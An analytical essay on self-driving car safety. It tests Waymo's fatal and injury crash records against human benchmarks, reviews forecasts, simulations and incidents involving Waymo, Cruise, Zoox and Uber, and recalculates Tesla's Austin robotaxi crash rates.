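Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving Level 4 vehicles in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. This is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average drivers, because average drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, and would have had none about a third of the time.

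For the period since then, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) identifies three fatal crashes involving Waymos in the federal files up to August 2026. Reyes, a Texas injury lawyer, has more reason to blame a robotaxi than to excuse it, but he concludes that the records do not establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

The earliest happened on January 19, 2025, in San Francisco and involved several vehicles. Early accounts did not hold the Waymo responsible, though Reyes cautions that they were not final findings.

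The next crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, at about 1:30 a.m. on September 14, 2025. According to Waymo, its empty car had slowed to 8 mph to turn right when a motorcycle hit its left rear corner. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that the car was yielding to a pedestrian, and that another vehicle ran over the rider less than a second after the impact and drove off. Police later identified the driver of a Camaro. As Reyes notes, the pending hit-and-run charge does not explain the initial impact, and nobody has published a finding on whether the Waymo slowed in a way a rider could have anticipated.

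In Dallas on August 7, 2026, an SUV hit a man who was crossing the street outside a crosswalk and threw him into the opposite lane, where he struck an empty Waymo. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, gives the company's account. The Waymo was traveling at about 24 mph when it detected the man some 150 feet ahead, and it began to slow in case he entered its lane. The SUV was going about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone and threw him roughly 30 feet. The Waymo had slowed to 5 mph when he hit its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault, but Reyes describes their account as preliminary.

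Waymo's published total of 271.3 million miles covers five areas through the end of June 2026. A test of that total should include the San Francisco and Tempe crashes but not the Dallas crash, which happened five weeks after that period and in a city the total does not cover.

A more recent crash could still be added to the list. On November 16, 2026, a car traveling at speed hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into the other. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported one life-threatening injury. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, the person in critical condition was the driver of the car that hit the Waymo, and police think speed may have contributed. The Machine Record's case file listed no death as of December 5. Federal statistics count deaths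 within 30 days of a crash, so if the driver dies by December 16, the crash will add two vehicles to Waymo's count, because both Waymos were in it.

### Reading off the result

At the Institute's human rate, average drivers would have had 5.98 involvements in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The Poisson formula gives the chance that a fleet with exactly the human level of risk would do as well as this or better:

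| Fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles | Chance of this many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 (Waymo's count) | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Two is 67 percent fewer than six, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 96 percent fewer to 21 percent more. The result points toward fewer deaths and narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a significant result.

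The expected number is uncertain. The Institute's human figure includes motorcycles, heavy trucks and faster roads than Waymo's cars mostly used, which makes it too high for this fleet. Waymo may drive more at night, which would make it too low. At human risk, the chance of a count of two or fewer would be 24 percent if the right number were 4, and 1.4 percent if it were 8. Waymo's cars also drive some miles with no one inside who could be killed, which makes the fleet look safer, as it does for injuries.

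If the test left out crashes that the Waymo did nothing to cause, the human count would need the same treatment. In the 2001 study of serious crashes, 57 percent of the drivers had contributed in some way, which would reduce the human count from 5.98 to 3.4. If Waymo's count were zero on that basis, the chance of such a result at human risk would be about 3 percent, which passes the threshold. But this is a weaker basis than counting every involvement, because the human figure relies on a 1990s sample and Waymo's relies on unfinished accounts of two crashes, one of them largely the company's own.

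More data may not strengthen the evidence soon. Waymo drove about 50 million miles from April to June 2026. If it drove another 50 million by the end of September, human drivers would be expected to have had about 7 fatal involvements over the same total distance, and Waymo would have had 3, counting Dallas. The chance of 3 or fewer at human risk would be about 8 percent, so the evidence that Waymo's risk is lower would be slightly weaker than before.

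### Whether serious injuries can stand in for deaths

The direct test is inconclusive, so the claim for deaths depends largely on whether the 95 percent fall in crashes with serious injury or worse indicates a fall in deaths.

Waymo argues that its cars have great potential to reduce deaths because they are designed to avoid the main causes of fatal collisions, which it lists as speeding, impaired and distracted driving, and passengers without seat belts. It also cites its reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, the software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also defends counting serious injuries and deaths together, because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would look good if researchers counted only the injuries.

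The argument from causes is strong where the danger would have come from the Waymo, because software does not get drunk. It is weaker where the danger comes from someone else, as in Tempe and Dallas, where another vehicle ran over or struck the person who died. The reconstructions address that case, but they are Waymo's own simulations. They also start from crashes that people had, so they cannot reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause.

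In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher gives a more general reason to look beyond the death count. He and his colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to ask how much accident-free driving adds to what someone could already claim about a car, since nobody would build one without taking many precautions first. Suppose, for example, that an observer initially thinks Waymo's fatal crash risk is equally likely to be the human one or a fifth of it. Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are about five times as likely under the lower risk, so the observer should now favor it by about five to one. The crash record is therefore some evidence that Waymo's risk is lower, although it fails a conventional statistical test.

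The same calculation counts against assuming that deaths have fallen by as much as serious injuries. If Waymo's fatal risk were 95 percent below that of human drivers, about 0.3 fatal crashes would be expected, and the chance of exactly two would be 3.3 percent. That is lower than the 4.5 percent chance if Waymo's risk were the same as that of human drivers. Two fatal crashes would be much more likely than in either case if the reduction were around two-thirds or four-fifths.

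Serious injuries can stand in for deaths only if about the same share of serious crashes is fatal for Waymo as for human drivers. For human drivers the share is about one in ten (6 of 58). Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or worse were in San Francisco and Phoenix, so they probably include both fatal crashes, which would make its share two in three. If its underlying share were one in ten, two or more of three crashes would be fatal only about 3 percent of the time.

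Waymo's two-step rule for counting serious injuries may explain part of this, because it can miss an injury more easily than a death. Reyes found four Waymo incidents filed as serious with hospitalization between June 2025 and July 2026, in addition to the two driverless ones in the Institute's data up to 2024. One of the four is probably a crash in Los Angeles on July 26, 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes that crash, in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed the center line and hit a Waymo.

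Leaving that one out and adding the two deaths gives about seven filings, while Waymo counts three. Police may have rated the others as less severe, which would justify leaving them out, and some may have had a test driver aboard. If all seven belonged in the count, the reduction would be 88 percent instead of 95, and two deaths among them would no longer be surprising.

Another explanation is that Waymo avoids most serious crashes, and those that remain disproportionately involve someone else driving very badly. Fast, reckless drivers can hit a stopped car and kill people whatever that car does. Deaths would then fall by less than serious injuries even if the software drove perfectly.

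Speed is another reason for caution. Henry Liu's objection about slow streets applies even more to deaths, because a car at 65 mph has about 3.4 times the energy of one at 35 mph, so a mistake that breaks an arm on a city street could kill on a freeway. In the Institute's study, only one of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes happened while the Waymo was going 45 mph or faster. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison. Its serious-injury record is therefore almost no evidence about fast roads, though it is good evidence about city streets.

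California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses self-driving cars in the state, restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The order cited three Waymo cars that entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and an incident involving highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard because workers are present in such zones and the pattern had continued after an earlier restriction and corrective steps in May. Despite the headline, the order covered only California, and Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets. It had previously allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

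Crash rates don't count incursions in which the car hits nothing, so a serious-injury rate could stay very low even if the cars had a fault that could eventually make one hit a worker. But a hidden fault would have to cause fatal crashes fairly often to make the cars' fatal crash rate higher than that of human drivers. If a fault caused one fatal crash per 300 million miles, there would be a 40 percent chance that it had not yet caused one in Waymo's record. Over the miles in that record, it would add only 0.9 expected fatal crashes, compared with the 6 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

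Errors shared by the whole fleet are harder to rule out. The Poisson formula treats crashes as independent, but every Waymo on the same software release can make the same mistake, as three cars did at one road closure. For this reason, Phil Koopman advises restarting the mileage count after each major update. The mailing-list researcher also warns that calculations from past mileage assume that nothing relevant changes.

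The harm from a bad software update depends on how long it stays on the road. Waymo has recently driven about 4 million miles a week, a distance over which human drivers would be involved in about 0.085 fatal crashes. An update that made every car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would lead to fewer than one fatal crash on average if the company withdrew it within a week, but eight or nine if it went unnoticed for ten weeks. A fleet ten times larger would reach that number in one week. Nobody could predict such an error from past serious-injury figures, so protection depends on testing before release and on how quickly the company stops its cars.

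## Finding which crashes disappear and which remain

A fleet can have far fewer crashes overall while one kind stays almost as common and a new kind appears. Before any company's self-driving cars had driven enough miles to show which crashes they prevent, researchers tried to predict this from records of crashes involving human drivers.

### The 2020 forecast

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, went back to the federal survey behind the 94 percent figure. Instead of relying on the one critical reason for each crash, they looked at all the driver-related factors that contributed to it and sorted these into five categories. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) explains what each category covers:

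| Category of driver error | Examples | Forecast for self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction; a blocked view; seeing a hazard too late | Prevent the 23% of crashes with no other kind of error |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol or drugs; falling asleep; a medical emergency | Prevent all of these, 10% of crashes |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding; illegal maneuvers; following too closely | Could remain, in 41% of crashes |
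| Execution and performance | The wrong evasive maneuver; overcorrecting | Could remain, in 23% of crashes |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another car's speed | Could remain, in 17% of crashes |

The researchers imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, with sensors that worked perfectly and systems that never failed. Even then, only 33 percent of crashes would certainly disappear, and the other 67 percent could remain. The shares for planning, execution and prediction errors add up to more than 67 percent because many crashes involved several kinds of error.

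The forecast counts a crash as a perception crash only if the driver made no other kind of error. If a driver looks at a phone while speeding, the forecast leaves that crash among those that could remain, even if looking up would have been enough to prevent it. The 23 percent is therefore probably lower than the share of crashes that perfect attention alone could prevent.

Some crashes have little to do with attention. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, describes a woman who drove a 1993 Toyota Camry down a wet curve at close to the 40 mph limit. The car, whose rear tires had no tread left, hit a quarter inch of standing water, spun across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole. The investigator gave the tires as the critical reason and listed the woman's speed as an associated factor. Another investigator did the reverse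 for the Isuzu pickup with nearly bald tires. A self-driving car with perfect vision and the same tires as the Camry would also have crashed, unless its software slowed well below the limit for the water.

The forecast therefore applies to cars that take the same risks as people. Speeding contributed to 23 percent of all the crashes and illegal maneuvers to 15 percent, and both are mostly deliberate. IIHS concluded that designers would have to put safety ahead of what riders want whenever the two conflict, for instance by making cars drive more slowly than a person would where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor.

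PAVE, a group whose members develop automated vehicles, objected on the day IIHS announced the study. Its *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argued that companies can program their cars never to speed or break traffic laws. PAVE attributed 38 percent of crashes to those two behaviors and added them to the 34 percent then in the headlines, for a total of 72 percent.

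That sum is an upper limit. It assumes that no crash involved both speeding and an illegal maneuver. Mueller's figures show some overlap between planning errors, since the four most common kinds add up to 44 percent of crashes but the whole category covers 41 percent. The sum also assumes that a speeding driver who misjudged a gap would not have crashed at the legal speed. The two sides were close on the main point. Jessica Cicchino, one of the study's researchers, said in Transport Topics' *Study* that cars that obeyed every traffic law would prevent more crashes than cars that drove like people. The two sides disagreed about which kind companies would build.

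Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, thought even one-third was too high, because cars with laser, radar and camera sensors can still miss an obstacle. Cicchino added that the benefit would be smaller while self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers, as they do in every city today.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo tried a more direct method in 2021. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues rebuilt real crashes on a computer and replaced one human driver at a time with the company's software.

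The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and obtained usable records for 92. They left out crashes on roads that had changed since or had speed limits above 45 mph, and did not replace motorcyclists, truck drivers or drivers towing trailers. This left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace in simulation. They call the person whose unexpected move began the crash the initiator, and the other party the responder. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

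| Type of crash | Initiator replaced: crashes avoided | Responder replaced: crashes avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 36 of 36 | 17 of 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | | | |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cyclist | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 52 of 52 | 32 of 39 | 4 | 3 |

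The software avoided every crash in the initiator role, but that was the easier test. Most of the human initiators had run a red light, failed to yield or drifted out of their lane, and software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane avoids those crashes almost by definition. In the responder role it avoided 32 crashes, and in 20 of those it needed no hard braking or sharp steering because it had already slowed or left enough room.

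In all four of the less severe crashes, another driver turned left in front of the simulated Waymo at the last moment. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated chance of a serious injury fell from 11 percent to 0.7 percent. In the three unchanged crashes, someone ran into the back of the Waymo, twice at a traffic light and once at a steady speed.

The replay is Waymo's own work, and it has a selection problem. Every human driver in it had been in a fatal crash, so an ordinary attentive driver would also have avoided many of these collisions. Waymo later reran the fatal crashes with NIEON, its model of a sober driver who is already watching the hazard. But according to *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, NIEON approaches each scene the same way the software did, so the comparison covers only last-second reactions. It leaves out the benefit of arriving at the right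 speed with enough room, which is how the software avoided most of the crashes.

Scanlon and colleagues warned against treating the result as a comprehensive estimate of safety. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) went further, citing the 94 percent figure as a reason to replace human drivers and saying that the study helped to validate that belief. The replay is better evidence than the 94 percent figure because it at least involved the software, and its prediction can be checked against Waymo's later record. If the prediction was right, the remaining crashes should mostly be ones in which another driver hits the Waymo from behind or turns in front of it too late for it to avoid a collision.

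### Injury crashes by type through June 2026

For each of Waymo's crash types, the next table gives the number of injury crashes that average drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles and the number that Waymo had. The last column gives the nearest equivalent from Teoh and colleagues, who counted police-reportable crashes of any severity over 50 million miles.

| Type of crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | Reduction in the Institute's study (95% confidence interval) |
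|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 61% (41 to 74) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 70% (53 to 81) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | Inconclusive |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 85% (60 to 94) |
| Side-to-side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 77% (55 to 88) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | Inconclusive |
| Secondary (after another collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% | |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | Inconclusive |
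| All others | 20 | 3 | 85% | |

These types account for 167 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The other 16, against about 35 expected, are probably head-on and backing collisions.

Nearly half of the crashes avoided, 389 of 841, would have happened at intersections. People have these crashes when they run lights, misjudge gaps or look without seeing, so the crashes fall into several of the forecast's categories. The single-vehicle crashes that have almost disappeared are the ones in which people speed, fall asleep or lose control. Both reductions are much larger than better perception and constant wakefulness would achieve under the forecast's assumptions. They do not refute the forecast, because it assumed cars that take human risks, whereas Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. They suggest that PAVE was right about what at least one company would build.

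The reduction at intersections is probably smaller than 96 percent. Waymo's benchmark heavily weights dense parts of San Francisco, where the Institute's human crash rate is much lower. The Institute's 61 percent figure covers T-bone and angle crashes of all severities. Even a 61 percent reduction would be large for a kind of crash that today's driver-assistance features do little to prevent.

The result for cyclists is less certain. Teoh and colleagues found 3 Waymo crashes with cyclists, compared with about 2.5 expected from human drivers. The confidence interval runs from 62 percent fewer crashes to 3.7 times as many, so the comparison is inconclusive. Waymo's own figure of an 86 percent reduction depends heavily on its benchmark. At the rate in the Institute's police records, average drivers would have had about 14 crashes with cyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had 9 with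 an injury, and chance alone could produce that count even if the true average were as high as 17.

That check is biased against Waymo, because police records miss many injured cyclists and the Institute averaged over whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people cycle. Even so, the result for pedestrians holds. At the Institute's human rate there would have been about 23 pedestrian crashes. Waymo had 7, and its true average could plausibly be as high as 14.

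### Who hits whom

Waymo had about half as many front-to-rear injury crashes as expected of human drivers, and more than four-fifths fewer injury crashes of most other types. As a result, front-to-rear crashes make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of those expected of human drivers.

Each rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. A driver who strikes other cars much less often than average should therefore stand out. In the Institute's data, Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle in 2 such crashes, a rate 91 percent lower than for human drivers. They were hit from behind in 13, a rate 40 percent lower, but the interval for that figure runs from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher, so chance could explain that reduction.

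*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, by Doyeon Jang, estimates how often self-driving cars hit the vehicle ahead without using mileage. Its method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses how often a group of cars is hit from behind as a rough measure of how much that group is on the road. It then divides the number of times the group hits the vehicle ahead by the number of times it is hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. For self-driving cars from all companies, in the more serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car. Without Waymo, which accounts for most of the data, the ratio was 0.143, with a wider interval of 0 to 0.45.

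Waymo does not say in how many of its 88 front-to-rear injury crashes its car hit the other vehicle. If Jang's ratio applies, its car hit the other vehicle in about 10 and was hit in the remaining 78. For average drivers, the 169 expected crashes would divide evenly, at about 85 each way. On this estimate, Waymo has prevented nearly nine-tenths of the crashes in which its car would hit another vehicle, but very few of those in which another vehicle would hit its car. The Institute's 40 percent is more favorable, but it covers far fewer crashes and leaves out minor complaints of pain, which Waymo counts.

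Rear-end crashes also remained in the Chandler replay, because a car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver who does not stop behind it. These crashes should become less common as self-driving cars replace human-driven ones. If every vehicle struck others as rarely as Waymo's do, rear-end crashes would fall by about nine-tenths. That scenario is closer to the all-automated future in the 2020 forecast than any result from a fleet in mixed traffic.

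Jang found that, across all companies and not just Waymo, turning and single-vehicle crashes also make up a smaller share of self-driving crashes than of human crashes. Depending on the definitions, the self-driving share was 23 to 46 percent of the human share for crashes in which one car turns across another's path, and 19 to 56 percent for single-vehicle crashes. These figures compare shares of crashes, not crash rates, so they cannot show that the other companies crash less. The finding on turns also depends partly on an AI model's reading of the crash accounts. When Jang replaced that reading with the simpler codes on the federal form, the difference narrowed, and with one way of weighting the human data it disappeared.

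### Whether hard braking invites rear-end crashes

A self-driving car that is struck may share the blame if it braked for no good reason. NHTSA has found unnecessary braking in two companies' cars.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Cruise in December 2022, after three reports of rear-end collisions. According to Smart Cities Dive, in all three the car had braked hard while driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that investigators examined 7,632 hard-braking events and concluded that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of those injured someone outside a car, such as a cyclist. In August 2024, Cruise recalled its entire American fleet, saying that the software could make the cars brake unexpectedly when it wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle following close behind or reacted to a false hazard ahead.

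The investigators found four collisions involving Zoox vehicles, three with injuries. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), Zoox recalled software that "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard." The company had sent the repaired version to every affected car four months before it filed the recall.

During the Cruise case, NHTSA also collected braking data from five other operators, but its closing summary gives no figures for them. The evidence for Waymo is therefore indirect. If its cars braked so abruptly that they caused many extra crashes, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human drivers. Neither the Institute's figures nor the estimate above shows a higher rate. The comparison could still miss a smaller effect, since a car that drove very smoothly might be hit less often than human drivers are.

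In intersection crashes and sideswipes, Jang found that self-driving cars were stationary at impact far more often than human-driven cars in the same position. In rear-end crashes they were stationary less often, at 52 percent compared with 65 percent. Jang takes this to mean that an unusual driving style does not contribute to rear-end crashes. But a car that has just braked sharply is often still moving when it is hit from behind, and the self-driving cars were moving more often, so these figures can't show whether driving style contributes.

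Other drivers may also follow self-driving cars too closely. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews several studies that found this. In a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, people left shorter gaps around a self-driving car, and the researchers concluded that people were exploiting its defensive driving. Wen and colleagues found shorter following times behind self-driving cars in Waymo's published data. In theory, if a car always yields, other drivers learn to take the gap.

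Short gaps are dangerous because even a fully attentive driver who follows one second behind and needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit a car that brakes as hard as it can. So a cautious car may be partly responsible for crashes that its own braking did not directly cause, and it can best reduce the risk by braking early and gently.

### Failures that machines add

A few well-known cases show errors that a human driver would probably not have made, or would have made differently.

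In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she crossed a road in Tempe. According to IIHS, the system had trouble identifying her at the roadside, then failed to predict that she would cross, and then failed to carry out the right evasive maneuver. The last two are prediction and execution errors, which, according to the 2020 forecast, would remain even with better sensors. A test driver was at the wheel, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone.

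In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her along the road. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably made her injuries worse. Most people would realize they had run someone over and stay where they were. Regulators grounded the fleet, and the following month Cruise recalled its software so that its cars would stay stopped after such a collision.

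The Austin school district reported that Waymo's cars kept passing school buses that had stopped for children, which Texas law forbids. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 cars. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car again passed a school bus that had stopped for children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of that incident, based on video.

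An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a query to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No," and the Waymo drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo, and nobody was hurt. The software had been right to stop and would probably have kept the car there if the worker had answered correctly, but it was designed to let one remote answer override what the car's cameras showed. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published the account in March.

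On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, went around its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. This account is preliminary and differs from NHTSA's early summary, in which she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV.

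NHTSA said in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it would examine whether the car had been appropriately cautious, given the time of day and the children nearby. The car's speed of 17 mph was legal, so the question is whether driving that fast was too risky. Suppose the software needs half a second to react and then brakes hard on dry pavement. The car would stop in about 26 feet from 17 mph and about 12 feet from 10 mph. A person who needs 1.5 seconds to react would take about 51 feet from 17 mph, so the Waymo may well have done better than a human driver at the same speed. But a careful parent might have driven past the same queue at 10 mph.

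### Whether human error has gone or moved

The Institute's researchers also judged whose mistake had mainly led to each crash. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported, they judged the Waymo to be the main contributor in 5 and possibly in another 5, which is at most 16 percent. If the same share applied to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, its cars would have been the main contributor to about 29. Average drivers would have been the main contributor to at least half of their 1,024, since one of the two drivers is usually the main contributor to a two-car crash. Waymo's number would then be roughly one-eighteenth of theirs.

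This estimate is rough because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts, which tend to understate the self-driving car's role, and judged crashes of all severities from an earlier period. Even if the true share were double, Waymo would still be the main contributor only about a ninth as often as people are. These cars have eliminated most human driver error and introduced a much smaller amount of other kinds of error.

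Some driver error has come back as design decisions. An engineer who sets how hard a car brakes for a doubtful object, or how fast it passes a school, makes a choice that a driver would otherwise make many times a day. A mistake in that choice affects every car, as in the recalls of 1,194 vehicles at Cruise and 258 at Zoox. It is also easier to fix, because one update changes the whole fleet, whereas decades of telling drivers not to follow too closely have changed much less. Fixes do not always work the first time. Two days after the January 12 incident, Austin's school district reported another Waymo passing a stopped bus on a special-needs route.

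None of the official findings above cites a faulty map as a cause. Errors by mappers are a reasonable worry for cars that depend on detailed maps, especially where a road has just closed or changed, but these cases provide no evidence of how common such errors are.

Remote staff do make mistakes, as the Austin worker did. These mistakes are more like ordinary human error than design errors are, because each one affects a single car and the worker may be tired, hurried or looking at a poor picture. The worker is also farther from the scene than any driver and has less to lose by guessing. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, and many answers presumably do get a stuck car moving without harm. One wrong answer is weak evidence about the risk without knowing how many questions the staff receive and how many they get wrong.

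## Checking whether the result holds for other companies, roads and cities

Waymo's record covers city streets in five areas that get almost no snow. Other companies' self-driving cars may do better or worse, and there is too little public data on most of them to tell. Tesla's robotaxis have had the most attention, and the early headlines about them compared numbers that measure different things.

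### Tesla's first 14 crashes in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human safety monitor aboard. It reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The cars had covered about 700,000 paid miles by the end of November, and journalists estimated 800,000 by mid-January. That estimate gives one crash every 57,000 miles, a figure Grzelewski (2026) credits to the electric-car news site Electrek in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*.

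Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, set the 14 crashes against two human rates:

| Human benchmark | Human crashes expected in 800,000 miles | Tesla's 14 crashes as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One minor collision per 229,000 miles (Tesla's safety report) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| One crash per 500,000 miles (NHTSA) | 1.6 | 8.8 |

This method gives the wrong answer for Waymo. Electrek counted 1,267 federal crash reports for Waymo over 125 million miles, or one every 98,600 miles. Compared with the 500,000-mile benchmark, Waymo would seem to crash five times as often as people, but Teoh and colleagues found that it crashes about a third as often.

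The biggest mismatch is that the federal reports include many contacts that no driver would mention to the police. The five Tesla crashes from December and January included one with a bus while the Tesla was stationary, two in which a Tesla reversed into something at 1 or 2 mph, and one with a truck at 4 mph. Only the fifth, in which a Tesla drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph, sounds like an ordinary crash. A later federal report even covers a pothole. According to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, a robotaxi in Dallas drove over one at about 29 mph in September 2026, and a rider said they had sought medical care. The federal file lists this as a minor injury with hospitalization.

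The 229,000-mile benchmark is a little fairer because it includes minor collisions that nobody reported, as EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) points out. But drivers do not record a 1 mph tap against a post as reliably as a company with cameras on every side of the car does.

The 500,000-mile benchmark also counts crashes instead of the vehicles involved in them. The average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, so human drivers would have been in about 2.6 such crashes over Tesla's distance, instead of 1.6. That correction alone cuts Tesla's crash rate from nearly nine times the human rate to about five times.

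The mileage may also be too low, because Tesla's figure covers only paid miles, while the federal order also covers crashes on unpaid ones. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If the same were true of Tesla, its cars would have driven about 1.5 million miles, and their crash rate would be roughly half the published one.

The safety monitor biases the comparison the other way. A person ready to stop the car presumably prevented some crashes, and Electrek notes that nobody outside Tesla knows how many. The 14 crashes therefore reflect the combined performance of the software and the monitor, and a poor result with a monitor would be more worrying than the same result without one.

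### Recalculating with the Institute's 22 percent

Teoh and colleagues judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 22 percent of the self-driving crashes in the federal files to police. Applying that share to Tesla gives about 3 crashes in 800,000 miles, or 3.8 per million miles. Average drivers in the Austin area had 3.48 per million miles on ordinary streets in 2024, so they would have had about 2.8 in 800,000 miles. Tesla's rate would be about the same as the human rate, but with only 3 crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 78 percent below the human rate to three times that rate.

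The 22 percent comes from reports filed under the broader rules that applied before June 2025. Every Tesla robotaxi crash happened after the change, so a larger share of Tesla's reports should involve crashes serious enough to report to police. The share also varied by company under the old rules, from 18 percent for Waymo to 35 percent for Cruise.

The newer data do not show the expected rise. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang's AI model rated 295 of 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, or 36 percent, as reportable or possibly reportable. Subtracting these counts from the full set's leaves 331 of 1,622 incidents for 2025 and 2026, or 20 percent. The later group includes some months under the old rule and is mostly one company's crashes. Still, there is no clear reason in these figures to move the share far in either direction, and 22 to 36 percent is a fair range to test.

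Tesla began removing its safety monitors on January 22, 2026. The newest count comes from Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company. It found 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal files since July 2025, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 in driverless cars. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, a figure that also appears in a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results, 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. The table repeats the calculation for both periods, using the Austin human rate throughout:

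| Share of federal reports counted | Monitor aboard, to mid-January 2026 (800,000 miles) | Driverless, to September 2026 (2 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, as in the headlines | 14 crashes, 5.0 times the human rate (2.7 to 8.4) | 24 crashes, 3.4 times (2.2 to 5.1) |
| 36 percent | 5 crashes, 1.8 times (0.6 to 4.2) | 9 crashes, 1.3 times (0.6 to 2.5) |
| 22 percent | 3 crashes, 1.1 times (0.2 to 3.1) | 5 crashes, 0.7 times (0.2 to 1.7) |

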